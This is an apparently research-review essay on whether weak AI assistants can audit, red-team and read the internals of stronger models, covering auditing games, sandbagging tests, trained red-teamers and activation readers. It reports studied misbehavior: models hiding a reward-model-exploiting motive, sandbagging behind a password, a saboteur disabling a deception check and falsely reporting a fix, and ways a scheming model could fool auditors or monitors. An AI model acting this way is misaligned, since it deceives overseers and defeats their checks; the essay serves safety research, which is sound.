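An investigator gets very little signal to learn from when its subject misbehaves only once in a million replies. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, worked on this problem in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. According to a profile of the lab in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, they trained investigators to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behavior in leading open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Unlike many jailbreaks, these prompts resemble what an ordinary user might write.

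Chowdhury and colleagues use a second model, which the Transluce talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* calls a "proposal model". It writes sample replies, and the researchers calculate how likely the subject would be to write them, so they don't have to wait for the subject to misbehave. Suppose the proposal model always writes replies that show the bad behavior, and the subject is typically a millionth as likely as the proposal model to write each one. Then the subject must misbehave at least about once in a million times. Chowdhury and colleagues call this lower limit the *propensity bound*. A prompt that raises the bound is an improvement, even if nobody has yet seen the subject misbehave.

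Finding a one-in-a-million behavior by sampling alone would take millions of replies. With the bound, a weak assistant can make progress using far fewer, provided the second model writes replies that the subject might plausibly give. If the second model writes in a style the subject never uses, the bound will be far too low, so a low bound does not mean that the behavior is rare. The researchers also have to specify the behavior in advance, unlike in open-ended auditing.

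### Whether training can replace general ability

An example from games suggests that a narrow skill can be enough to beat a stronger system. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* notes that even superhuman game-playing systems remain vulnerable to attack. It cites Wang and colleagues (2023), who trained programs that reliably beat one of the strongest Go-playing systems, although human amateurs could beat those programs. The programs won by exploiting a weakness they had found by practicing against that one system.

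Practice also helps more capable attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other. Its attacks were crude at first but became more complex, and it had some success against every model it trained with. GPT-5.5's success rate also rose significantly, without this training, when the researchers gave it a tool for trying its attacks on the defender. Some of an attacker's apparent skill may therefore come from being able to test ideas before committing to one, and a lab can provide that ability to a weak assistant as easily as to a strong one.

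A trained attacker can also beat a general-purpose one when both can keep trying. The red-teamer in *SIRAJ* (2025) was trained on three-round sessions, but its success against GPT-5 kept rising when it got more rounds. It gained more from the extra rounds than DeepSeek-R1 did, a general reasoning model with no red-teaming training. After training, 94 percent of its test runs still differed from one another, about the same as for R1, so it was not just repeating one attack.

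These results are fairly good evidence that training can replace general ability for one kind of red-teaming, where the lab can name the behavior, score progress and let the attacker practice on the subject. They are much weaker evidence about a subject that changes in response. Once a developer fixes the weaknesses an investigator has found, the investigator needs new ideas. A small model might find them with more practice, or it might have already found everything it could, and Li and colleagues' results against GPT-4o and Claude give some reason to expect the second. The experiments also used ordinary subjects. Trained investigators tend to reuse strategies that worked before, so a scheming subject could notice their style and behave well whenever it appears.

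### Whether the skill is itself dangerous

A small investigator avoids many of the risks that make a lab want a restricted assistant. A 1-billion-parameter model that writes one prompt at a time can hardly plan an escape or sabotage a research program. But the lab has trained it to make other models misbehave, and some of its attacks work on models it wasn't trained against. Anyone who stole the investigator could use it against public chatbots. The theft would be more serious if the lab had trained the investigator against its newest model, because the lab might not have fixed that model's weaknesses yet.

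The skill would be more dangerous in a capable assistant. Labs often use AI models to monitor other AI models, and an assistant that has practiced breaking models might get a harmful action past its monitor. This is especially likely if the monitor is a copy or close relative of the model the assistant practiced on, given how well Li and colleagues' prompts carried over from one Llama model to another. A lab that teaches its general research assistant to red-team could make the assistant less trustworthy, even if its test scores stay the same.

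It would be safer to keep the attack-writing skill in a separate small model that can send text only to a test copy of the subject. The general assistant could choose which behaviors to look for and read the results without learning to write the attacks. It might still learn from successful prompts if it saw them, so the lab would want to give it a description of each weakness instead of the prompt.

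## Finding planted behaviors: what limits an auditor

An auditor, unlike a red-teamer, does not know which behavior to look for or whether there is one to find. Nobody can fully check an auditor's report on a real model, because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults.

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a hidden trait, or *planted behavior*, into a model and give the model to an auditor without revealing the trait. The auditor can be a team of people, an AI agent or both. It investigates the model and reports its findings, which the researchers check against what they planted.

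### One motive behind dozens of habits

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the mistakes of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, and its hidden motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Auditors had to name the motive to win, so listing every habit was not enough. Three of the four human teams named it.

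In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent play the same game. The agent could chat with the subject, search its training data and use tools for reading its internals. It won 13 percent of the time, and it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent.

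That gain is smaller than it looks. If each agent has an independent 13 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 43 percent with four agents and 94 percent with twenty. The pooled system did about as well as four independent agents would if someone could always recognize the correct answer. If it used many more than four, then either the agents made the same mistakes or the pooling step sometimes failed to pick the right answer.

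In both versions of the game, the auditor was probably more capable than the model it audited. That model was small. The human auditors were researchers, and Bricken and colleagues built their agents when Anthropic was auditing the newer Claude 4 models. They also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate might be lower on a game they had not used.

The auditor's success depended heavily on what it could look at. Bricken and colleagues found that the training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in a later rerun without the training data, agents with a new tool that puts a model's internal activity into words found the motive in 12 percent of runs. Agents with only chat or an older interpretability tool almost never found it. A lab could give a restricted assistant access to the stronger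 model's training data without making the assistant more capable.

### One auditor and 56 subjects

AuditBench is better for learning where an auditor fails, because Sheshadri and colleagues varied the subject and the tools but kept the auditor the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each subject 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. The main results are all for subjects based on Llama 3.3 70B, so the auditor was probably again more capable than the subject.

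The researchers made four versions of each of the 14 behaviors by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of then training the subject not to confess. They taught the behavior through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4, whose role the subject then played. The milder method of training against confession gave the subject good replies to imitate, and the stronger one, KTO, also penalized confessions.

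The auditor's success depended heavily on this training. It found the behavior in 51.3 percent of runs, averaged over all the tools, when subjects had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. The average was 22.2 percent when subjects had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. The best tool overall reached 86.6 percent on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

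All of these subjects started from the same model, so the gap in general ability between auditor and subject can explain little of the difference. To predict which audits would succeed, a lab would need to know how the subject acquired the behavior, not only how much weaker its assistant was than the subject. Behaviors learned from documents seem easier to find, because the subject has read descriptions of its own behavior. Before any training against confession, such subjects confessed in response to about 51 percent of test prompts, compared with 9 percent for those that had learned from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of subject best resembles a misaligned frontier model.

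Detection also depended on the type of behavior. The auditor reliably noticed through chat alone when subjects flattered the user or promoted themselves in ordinary replies. It rarely caught a subject that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, because the auditor had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher.

Some audits may fail because the model hardly has the trait the auditor is looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered Qwen model. Only seven passed. Weak behaviors are less of a concern for the main results, because the larger Llama subjects all showed their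 behaviors more strongly than the untrained model did.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest subjects, where they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made little difference on conversation-trained subjects with the milder training, and lowered success by three or four percentage points on subjects with the stronger training. The gains were larger for a few behaviors. For example, using chat alone, the auditor identified a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs on the easiest version. With a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can label, the auditor found features about AI governance and succeeded in eight of 16 runs. With the best black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

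### Why good tools fail in an agent's hands

Some tools produced plenty of evidence when tested separately but did little to help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three reasons for it.

Auditors often didn't use their tools, or used them badly. One tool let the auditor have the subject continue plain text outside the usual chat format, where it might reveal things it hides as an assistant. The auditor never used this tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Another tool let the auditor write the first words of the subject's reply, but the auditor often chose words the subject would probably have said anyway.

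A helper model fixed this by writing 20 or 100 varied openings at a time and returning all the results. Without the helper, the three tools of this kind did no better than chat, at about 35 percent. With it, they scored between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. The helper was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the improvement did not require a more capable model. Better software can therefore compensate for a restricted assistant's lack of initiative.

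Noisy tools also distracted auditors from better ideas. In one condition, auditors could read summaries of conversations Petri had held with the subject. Most of Petri's standard scenarios at the time involved dramatic opportunities for sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviors. Auditors that read the summaries questioned the subject about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Compared with chat alone, the summaries helped auditors notice subjects that gave in to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but auditors found a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64 runs, down from 60). Overall, success fell from 35.5 percent with chat alone to 30.9 percent with the summaries.

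The remaining reason, and the hardest to fix with software, is that auditors sometimes saw the right evidence and did not work out what it meant. One subject cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder turned up features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Another subject grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but auditors mistook it for flattery.

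Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right hypothesis among many is hard. Another result from Bricken and colleagues fits this. They built a separate agent that writes a test for a behavior from a description of it. In 88 percent of runs, the test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it, and the failures were mostly on subtle or rare behaviors. That rate is far higher than the 13 percent for finding an unknown motive, though the games are too different for an exact comparison.

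A restricted assistant would lose the most in forming hypotheses, if that depends on general ability. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools. But AuditBench used only one auditor model, so it cannot show how fast any of these problems shrink as the auditor improves.

### Deciding whether anything is hidden

Every subject in AuditBench had a planted behavior, so the auditor never had to consider that there might be nothing to find, and it was not penalized for its nine or ten wrong guesses. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models with no planted behavior. A red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models underperformed and on which tests. The blue team used AI agents to read and compare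 transcripts.

The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were based on Llama 3.3 70B. The red team trained them to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a hidden password. Cedar underperformed on nearly everything, and Oak only on a set of computer security challenges. The three models that weren't sandbagging had features designed to look suspicious. One kept using double negatives, and another sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with oddly poor scores.

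After 160 hours, the blue team had correctly classified one of the five models. It estimated a more than 90 percent chance that each innocent model was sandbagging, and called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". The team was allowed to compare each of the five with a small model it knew to be harmless, but that model was Llama 3.1 8B, which Cedar was imitating. A stronger model could fool a restricted assistant in the same way by making the same kinds of mistakes as the assistant.

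The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example of a task restored a sandbagging model's full performance on it. This exposed Cedar, and the team also cleared one innocent model, but its final score was still only two out of five. The team ran out of time to try the method on the security challenges, where later analysis showed it would have exposed Oak. Training also improved some of the innocent models, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

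Removing the sandbagging may be enough for a lab that only wants to know how capable its model is. A weak assistant can run the training that removes it, but may not be able to supply correct examples to train on. The blue team's examples came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than any of the subjects. An assistant weaker than its subject would need either people to write examples for the hardest tasks or tasks whose answers a computer can check. Examples from tasks where the model was already doing its best are a poor substitute, because training on them generally left the sandbagging on other tasks intact.

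The result also suggests that checking a hypothesis is not always the easy part of an audit. The blue team knew exactly what it was looking for and still did worse than a coin flip would on average. Taylor and Bloom note in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that this game was mostly about weighing evidence for a given hypothesis, while auditors in the game by Marks and colleagues had to find one. Checking is easy when a behavior leaves a distinctive sign, such as chocolate in a recipe, but a wrong answer on a physics test looks much the same whether the model is hiding its ability or lacks it.

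The blue team was, by ordinary measures, more capable than the models it audited, which were open models well short of the frontier. But it was really competing with the red team, which had just as many researchers and had chosen both the models and the tests. In all of these games, people designed the concealment and trained it into the subject, so we can learn little from the games about a subject that is more capable than its auditor and works out for itself how to hide. Taylor and Bloom think such a model could be easier to catch, because it might have to plan its deception in written reasoning that an auditor can read, or harder, because it might adapt to the auditor's methods.

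### Three saboteurs and a human reader

Anthropic has also tested its own audit procedure this way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work and prepared two benign versions for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to evade audits. In one transcript, a saboteur had to fix a program that checked AI outputs for deception but kept running out of memory. The saboteur turned off the deception check and reported that it had fixed the problem.

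Petri, the automated auditor, produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit, starting from about 700 instructions. A human researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly. He was more than 97 percent sure of each saboteur and put the chance that each benign model was a saboteur below 50 percent.

The automated auditor found clear evidence against all three saboteurs, but its summary and average scores exposed only the one trained for the most blatant sabotage. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but it lost this information when it combined thousands of them. For example, if ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 out of 10 for misbehavior and the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.03, a difference nobody would notice. The benign models also misbehaved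 more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if it had compared the saboteurs with the released Sonnet 4.5.

This failure seems fairly easy to fix, because the auditor had already done the difficult part. The human found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the judge had marked as bizarre. A weak assistant could give a human its 50 highest-scoring transcripts instead of an average score. The subjects were all versions of Sonnet 4.5, but Treutlein and colleagues do not name the model that audited them, so we can't tell whether the auditor was weaker or stronger than its subjects.

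### Changing the auditor and keeping the subject

The results above do not compare a weak AI auditor with a strong one on the same subject, which is the comparison a lab would most want before restricting its assistant. *Audit tools of the trade* comes closest. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited the same two subjects, DeepSeek V4 Flash and another copy of Grok 4.5. The researchers told the auditor which behavior to look for and had judge models score how strongly the subject showed it, but they did not plant any behaviors. Most combinations of auditor, subject and instructions had 20 runs.

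The choice of auditor greatly affected the scores for one behavior, *reward hacking*, which here meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. With Grok as the auditor, the two subjects averaged 4.8 and 3.9 out of 10. With GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored near the bottom of the scale. Anyone who used only GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers chose as an example of frontier ability, might have concluded that neither subject engaged in reward hacking.

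Scores rose in all four pairings when the researchers gave the auditors transcripts of the subject's behavior on a related benchmark. In one pairing with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the improvement remained when the auditors got only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark. So a paragraph about how a behavior tends to appear made a bigger difference than the choice between these two auditors. A lab could easily write such a paragraph for a restricted assistant if its researchers already know what they are worried about.

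More material did not always help. Access to a real codebase, which was meant to make the scenarios more convincing, cut Grok's scores from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. The benchmark transcripts also stopped helping when the researchers framed the same behavior differently, so the details of the setup may matter as much as the auditor.

The study is weak evidence about capability. Grok may have done better because it was more willing, rather than more skilled. The researchers picked it for having fewer guardrails, and safeguards blocked many of GPT-5.6 Sol's audits of a different behavior. Neither auditor was clearly weaker than its subjects, since Grok audited itself and DeepSeek V4 Flash was the study's example of a smaller model.

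### Making up for a weak auditor

The subject model could supply some of the ability that the auditor lacks. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of a model. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that made each copy describe its own behavior when asked. With the adapter attached to AuditBench subjects it had not seen in training, an auditor succeeded in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the best earlier tool. Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected an error in some of the subjects' training data and rerun their experiments. The best earlier tool now scores 58.0 percent, so the adapter may have no lead.

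The adapter worked better on larger subjects. On behaviors similar to those in its training, its accuracy rose from 37.7 percent for a subject with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent for one with 14 billion, so in this test a more capable subject made the auditor's job easier. But the subjects had no goal of their own to protect, and the reports were incomplete. On a replica of the model with the chocolate recipes, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 odd habits, compared with two without it, but it never identified the motive. It also falsely reported sandbagging. Sandbagging was described in 33.0 percent of the replies from Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models, and in 15.8 percent of those from similar models that were not sandbagging. An auditor would still have to work out which reports were true and what connected them.

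Running a small model many times in parallel takes little compute, but it produces a long list of suspicions. In the AuditBench case where an auditor using only chat found the bias against AI regulation once in 16 runs, pooling the runs would give up to 160 guesses to test, very few of them correct. Even if a test wrongly confirmed only one false guess in 20, the lab would end up with about eight false findings beside the true one. Bricken and colleagues could also check their tests against models known to lack the behavior, but a lab may not have such a version of its newest model.

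Human review helps with that list, but people differ widely in how much they gain from working with an AI. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make a model fail, with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised their average success rate from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, but 35 of them had no success either way and six did worse with help. The reader in the saboteur test was an expert, and the evidence he needed was explicit. For example, one saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

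Reading transcripts is much less effective for catching a saboteur whose every action could pass for an honest mistake. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that an auditor might have to compare average performance across many tasks, for example to check whether a model writes worse code for safety projects than for others. A weak assistant could easily collect those results if the tasks had checkable answers. But it would first have to suspect that the model treats safety projects differently, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their current agents carry out this kind of investigation effectively.

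## Reading the internals of a stronger model

A saboteur whose every action could pass for an honest mistake may still represent its aim in its activations. An assistant that could put those activations into words would not have to rely on the saboteur's actions to detect it. Researchers call a model that puts activations into words an *explainer*. AuditBench's auditor gained little overall from white-box tools, which researchers had built for it. A lab with a restricted assistant would also have to decide which model should read the activations, and whether a weak model can.

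### Describing one neuron at a time

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much weaker GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 is given passages marked with how strongly the neuron responded to each word, and it writes a short description such as "names of cities". A second model, the *simulator*, then predicts the neuron's activity on new text from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

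Suppose the neuron's activity on the words "She flew from Paris to Rome" is 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 8. A simulator given the description "names of cities" might predict 10 for both Paris and Rome, which scores almost 1. Given "places in France", it would predict 10 for Paris and 0 for Rome, which still scores 0.69. In a passage that mentioned only Paris, the wrong description would score as well as the right one.

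In its summary of the work, OpenAI says that scores rose with the explainer's capability, although GPT-4 still did worse than people. The method also worked poorly on larger subjects, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Both trends suggest that a restricted assistant would do worse, since it would be a weaker explainer working on a larger subject. But the vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly even though it was far more capable than GPT-2, and only about one neuron in 300 got a score of 0.8 or more. The explainer's capability was probably not the main obstacle, since a neuron may respond to several unrelated things that no short description can cover.

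Even descriptions with good scores were not very reliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates among the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

Later work mostly describes sparse autoencoder features, which tend to have clearer meanings than single neurons, and often uses cheaper explainers. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2024) fine-tuned small models to explain and simulate, whereas Bills and colleagues had prompted GPT-4. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to describe a feature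 without seeing example passages. An adapter converts features from a different model into a form the explainer can use, so the explainer and subject need not be related.

### How much the choice of explainer matters

Anyone comparing explainers by their scores has to know how much the scores depend on other things. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the process at a time: the collection of texts, the random sample of passages from it, the explainer, and the wording of the description. They then measured how far each feature kept its score, using

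$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within features}}$$

A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the researchers change something, and a value near 0 means the scores are mostly noise.

With the simulator method, scores for features of Apertus-8B, the larger of the two subject models, had a reliability of 0.44 across explainers, 0.16 across text collections and slightly below zero across random samples. Scores were more reliable with *detection*, in which a model only sorts passages by whether they activate the feature. Reliability was then 0.85 across explainers, 0.41 across text collections and 0.07 across random samples. With either method, the ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

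The two explainers were Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, so the study did not compare a weak explainer with a frontier one. Its results do suggest that a lab should test its descriptions on more passages before paying for a better explainer. A small difference between two explainers in a single run probably means very little.

### Readers made from the subject

An auditor would rather ask a question about a model's activations than read a long list of feature descriptions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of the subject model, the oracle, to answer such questions. They ran the subject on a prompt, recorded its activations, and inserted them at placeholder positions in the oracle's input, next to a question such as whether the text is positive. The training questions, which had known answers, covered the subject's instructions, the type of text,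 and the words just before or after the recorded activations. Training on about a million examples took 90 GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is a small amount of compute for a lab.

One test used 20 models trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had trained only on activations from the original model, before the secret was added. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle usually answers even when its confidence is low.

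*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that in many tests of this kind, an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, which any model with the transcript could do. A good score on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that an oracle can find something hidden. Reconstruction does not explain the secret-word result, because the word was not in the text.

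A *natural language autoencoder* describes a model's activations in text without needing questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the subject model. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the *reconstructor* rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

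The verbalizer's text often contains false details. For example, when given an activation from a passage on Korean historical records, it named a royal chronicle that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred at neighboring words were more likely to be true.

A more serious concern is that the two copies could develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor understands. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found such codes consistently in a synthetic test where the truth was known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of them in their own systems, where paraphrasing the text, reordering it or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Accurate reconstruction alone therefore does not show that an explanation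 is true, and a lab would have to run checks like these on each new reader.

The introspection adapters that Shenoy and colleagues trained are the extreme case of this approach, because the subject model writes the report itself. The researchers also tested an adapter on nine models that had been secretly fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A summarizing model identified the failure to refuse from the adapter's answers in 57.8 percent of runs, even though the adapter had never been trained on anything like it. The reports did not mention the cipher, so a lab would have learned that something was wrong with the model but not how an attacker could exploit it.

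### Whether a model reads itself best

All these readers start from the subject model, which raises the question of whether a different model could do as well. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several explainers to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). The table gives two scores out of 100. The first is a judge model's rating of how well descriptions of unseen features matched reference descriptions, and the second is the simulator score for descriptions of whole activations.

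| Explainer | Unseen features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 76.0 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations matched first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Llama 3.1 70B is much more capable than the 8B model but was worse at reading the 8B model's activations than the 8B model itself. The 70B model's activations are longer lists of numbers, so it needed an extra layer to convert the 8B model's activations into its own format. Training that layer beforehand to match the two models' activations closed most of the gap on single features and a little over half of it on whole activations.

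Li and colleagues think an explainer's performance depends on how similar its activations are to the subject's. The result for Llama 3 8B supports this, since that older model did as well as the subject. A restricted assistant from an earlier generation might therefore read a new model's activations well if its own are similar enough. The 70B result also suggests that a lab can partly make up for a mismatch, although no experiment here used the same matching with an explainer smaller than its subject.

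The subject also learned to explain itself from fewer examples. With 0.8 percent of the training features, it reached 71 percent of its final score on unseen features, while Qwen3 8B reached only 35 percent of its own, lower final score. In another test, the explainer had to predict whether and how removing a hint would change Qwen3 8B's answer to a question. After training, Qwen3 8B was exactly right 83 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 58 percent. Before training, Qwen3 8B was exactly right only 9 percent of the time, so being the subject helped little until the model was trained to explain itself.

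Other experiments have conflicting results on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behavior than an explanation by another model, even a stronger one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. When Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to predict both their own behavior and each other's, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

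*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that self-access is possible for certain tasks but not universal or reliable. It also cites a finding that agents with tools for reading activations were no better at predicting how a model would behave if its situation changed than agents with transcripts alone. This is fairly good news for a restricted assistant, because an outsider with enough examples of the subject's behavior may lose little on some tasks without access to its internals.

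### A small reader that beat the copy

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report the clearest result from a reader that was actually weaker than the model it read. They trained readers to reconstruct a short text from a single activation. A separate model then answered questions about the text's gist and details using only the reconstruction.

A reader based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.64 out of 1 when its subject was Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. A copy of Mistral trained the same way scored 0.59, and an activation oracle made from Mistral scored 0.50. Even a Qwen3 reader with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.52.

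The copy was ahead at first, 0.47 to 0.41. The 4-billion-parameter reader overtook it only after several rounds of further training, in which the researchers had each reader produce several reconstructions and taught it to prefer the better ones. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that similarity helped most when training was scarce. It also suggests that a small reader that isn't a copy can catch up if the lab gives it enough training.

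Two features of the experiment limit its relevance to alignment research. Qwen3-32B, a model larger than the subject, judged the reconstructions during training and answered the questions in the test, so the small reader did only the translation, not the interpretation. The judging also required the original text for comparison. A lab has the text it gave the subject, but it has no original copy of a hidden plan to score a reader's attempts against.

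### Trusting a copy of the suspect

A lab that uses a copy of the subject as its reader no longer has a weak or restricted assistant. If the subject is scheming, its goals might survive the short training that turns the copy into a reader, and the copy could leave out anything that would expose the subject. The risk is smaller than with a full research assistant, because a reader only receives an activation and returns text, without tools or network access. But the lab would be relying on that text to decide whether the subject is safe.

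Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training a verbalizer for reconstruction may keep it honest even when the subject model would lie, since the verbalizer does better by reporting everything in the activation. They have some evidence for this. They built a verbalizer from the model that exploited reward models and put chocolate in recipes, and when they used it to study that same model, its text still mentioned reward-model biases. However, that model had learned to hide its motive in conversation, not to mislead a verbalizer reading its activations. A model that understood how the lab would examine it might also mislead the verbalizer.

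One way to reduce the problem is to build the reader from an earlier, trusted version of the model. Karvonen and colleagues in effect did this, since their oracles came from the models before the secrets were added. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to natural language autoencoders in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of a model trained to hide a word, then had the original's verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the hidden word for most of the models. Reconstruction quality fell noticeably only for the largest model, which is slightly worrying for a lab that wants to study a frontier model.

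An earlier version helps most with traits that appeared after it. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviors. When they added the behavior after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22 to 26 percent of answers. When they made the adapter from a model that already had the behavior, the rate fell to 8 to 10 percent. The adapter still helped in that case, since the models never reported these behaviors without one. But a goal that formed early in training could be in every version the lab has, including the one it trusts.

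### Probes

Some methods avoid the choice between a copy and an outsider because they need almost no intelligence to run. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tests an activation for one property. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Ordinary statistical software finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labeled examples, such as activations from true and false statements. A weak assistant can fit a probe to a frontier model as easily as to a small one. In a 2024 study described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, simple probes detected when "sleeper agents" were about to behave dangerously. Researchers had trained these models to seem safe until they met a particular trigger. Anthropic later compared ways of reusing a model's internal activity to reduce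 the computation needed for monitoring.

Choosing the examples is the difficult part. Suppose the assistant trains a probe for deception on stories in which villains lie and on factual articles that are true. The probe may learn to recognize fiction and then miss a lie in a research report. The assistant has to anticipate this and add stories with honest characters and articles with false claims. Barez and colleagues also caution researchers to consider what they can conclude from finding information in a network. A probe may show that a model represents a statement as false without showing that the model intends to deceive anyone.

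### Testing how quickly a model learns to misbehave

*Limited-parameter finetuning* tests for a hidden behavior without reading the activations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* starts from the idea that a model which already has a behavior should need less training to show it openly. The researchers fine-tune the subject on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behavior but update only a random part of the trainable parameters, usually 3 to 25 percent. They then compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples:

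$$R = \frac{\text{behavior score after limited training}}{\text{behavior score after full training}}$$

An *R* close to 1 suggests that the model already had the behavior, while an *R* close to 0 suggests that it would have had to learn it from scratch.

One of the models tested was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that triggered this, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained 5 percent of the parameters, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. These results matched the search, and the method did not need a prompt that triggered the behavior.

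This would be especially useful when a subject misbehaves only if it believes nobody is checking. The researchers built five small models of this kind. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the first words of the model's reply, could not distinguish them from harmless versions, but limited-parameter finetuning could. The finetuning examples did not have to match the hidden behavior exactly. In the test on AuditBench models, texts calling for the rapid release of frontier models were close enough to expose a model that opposed AI regulation.

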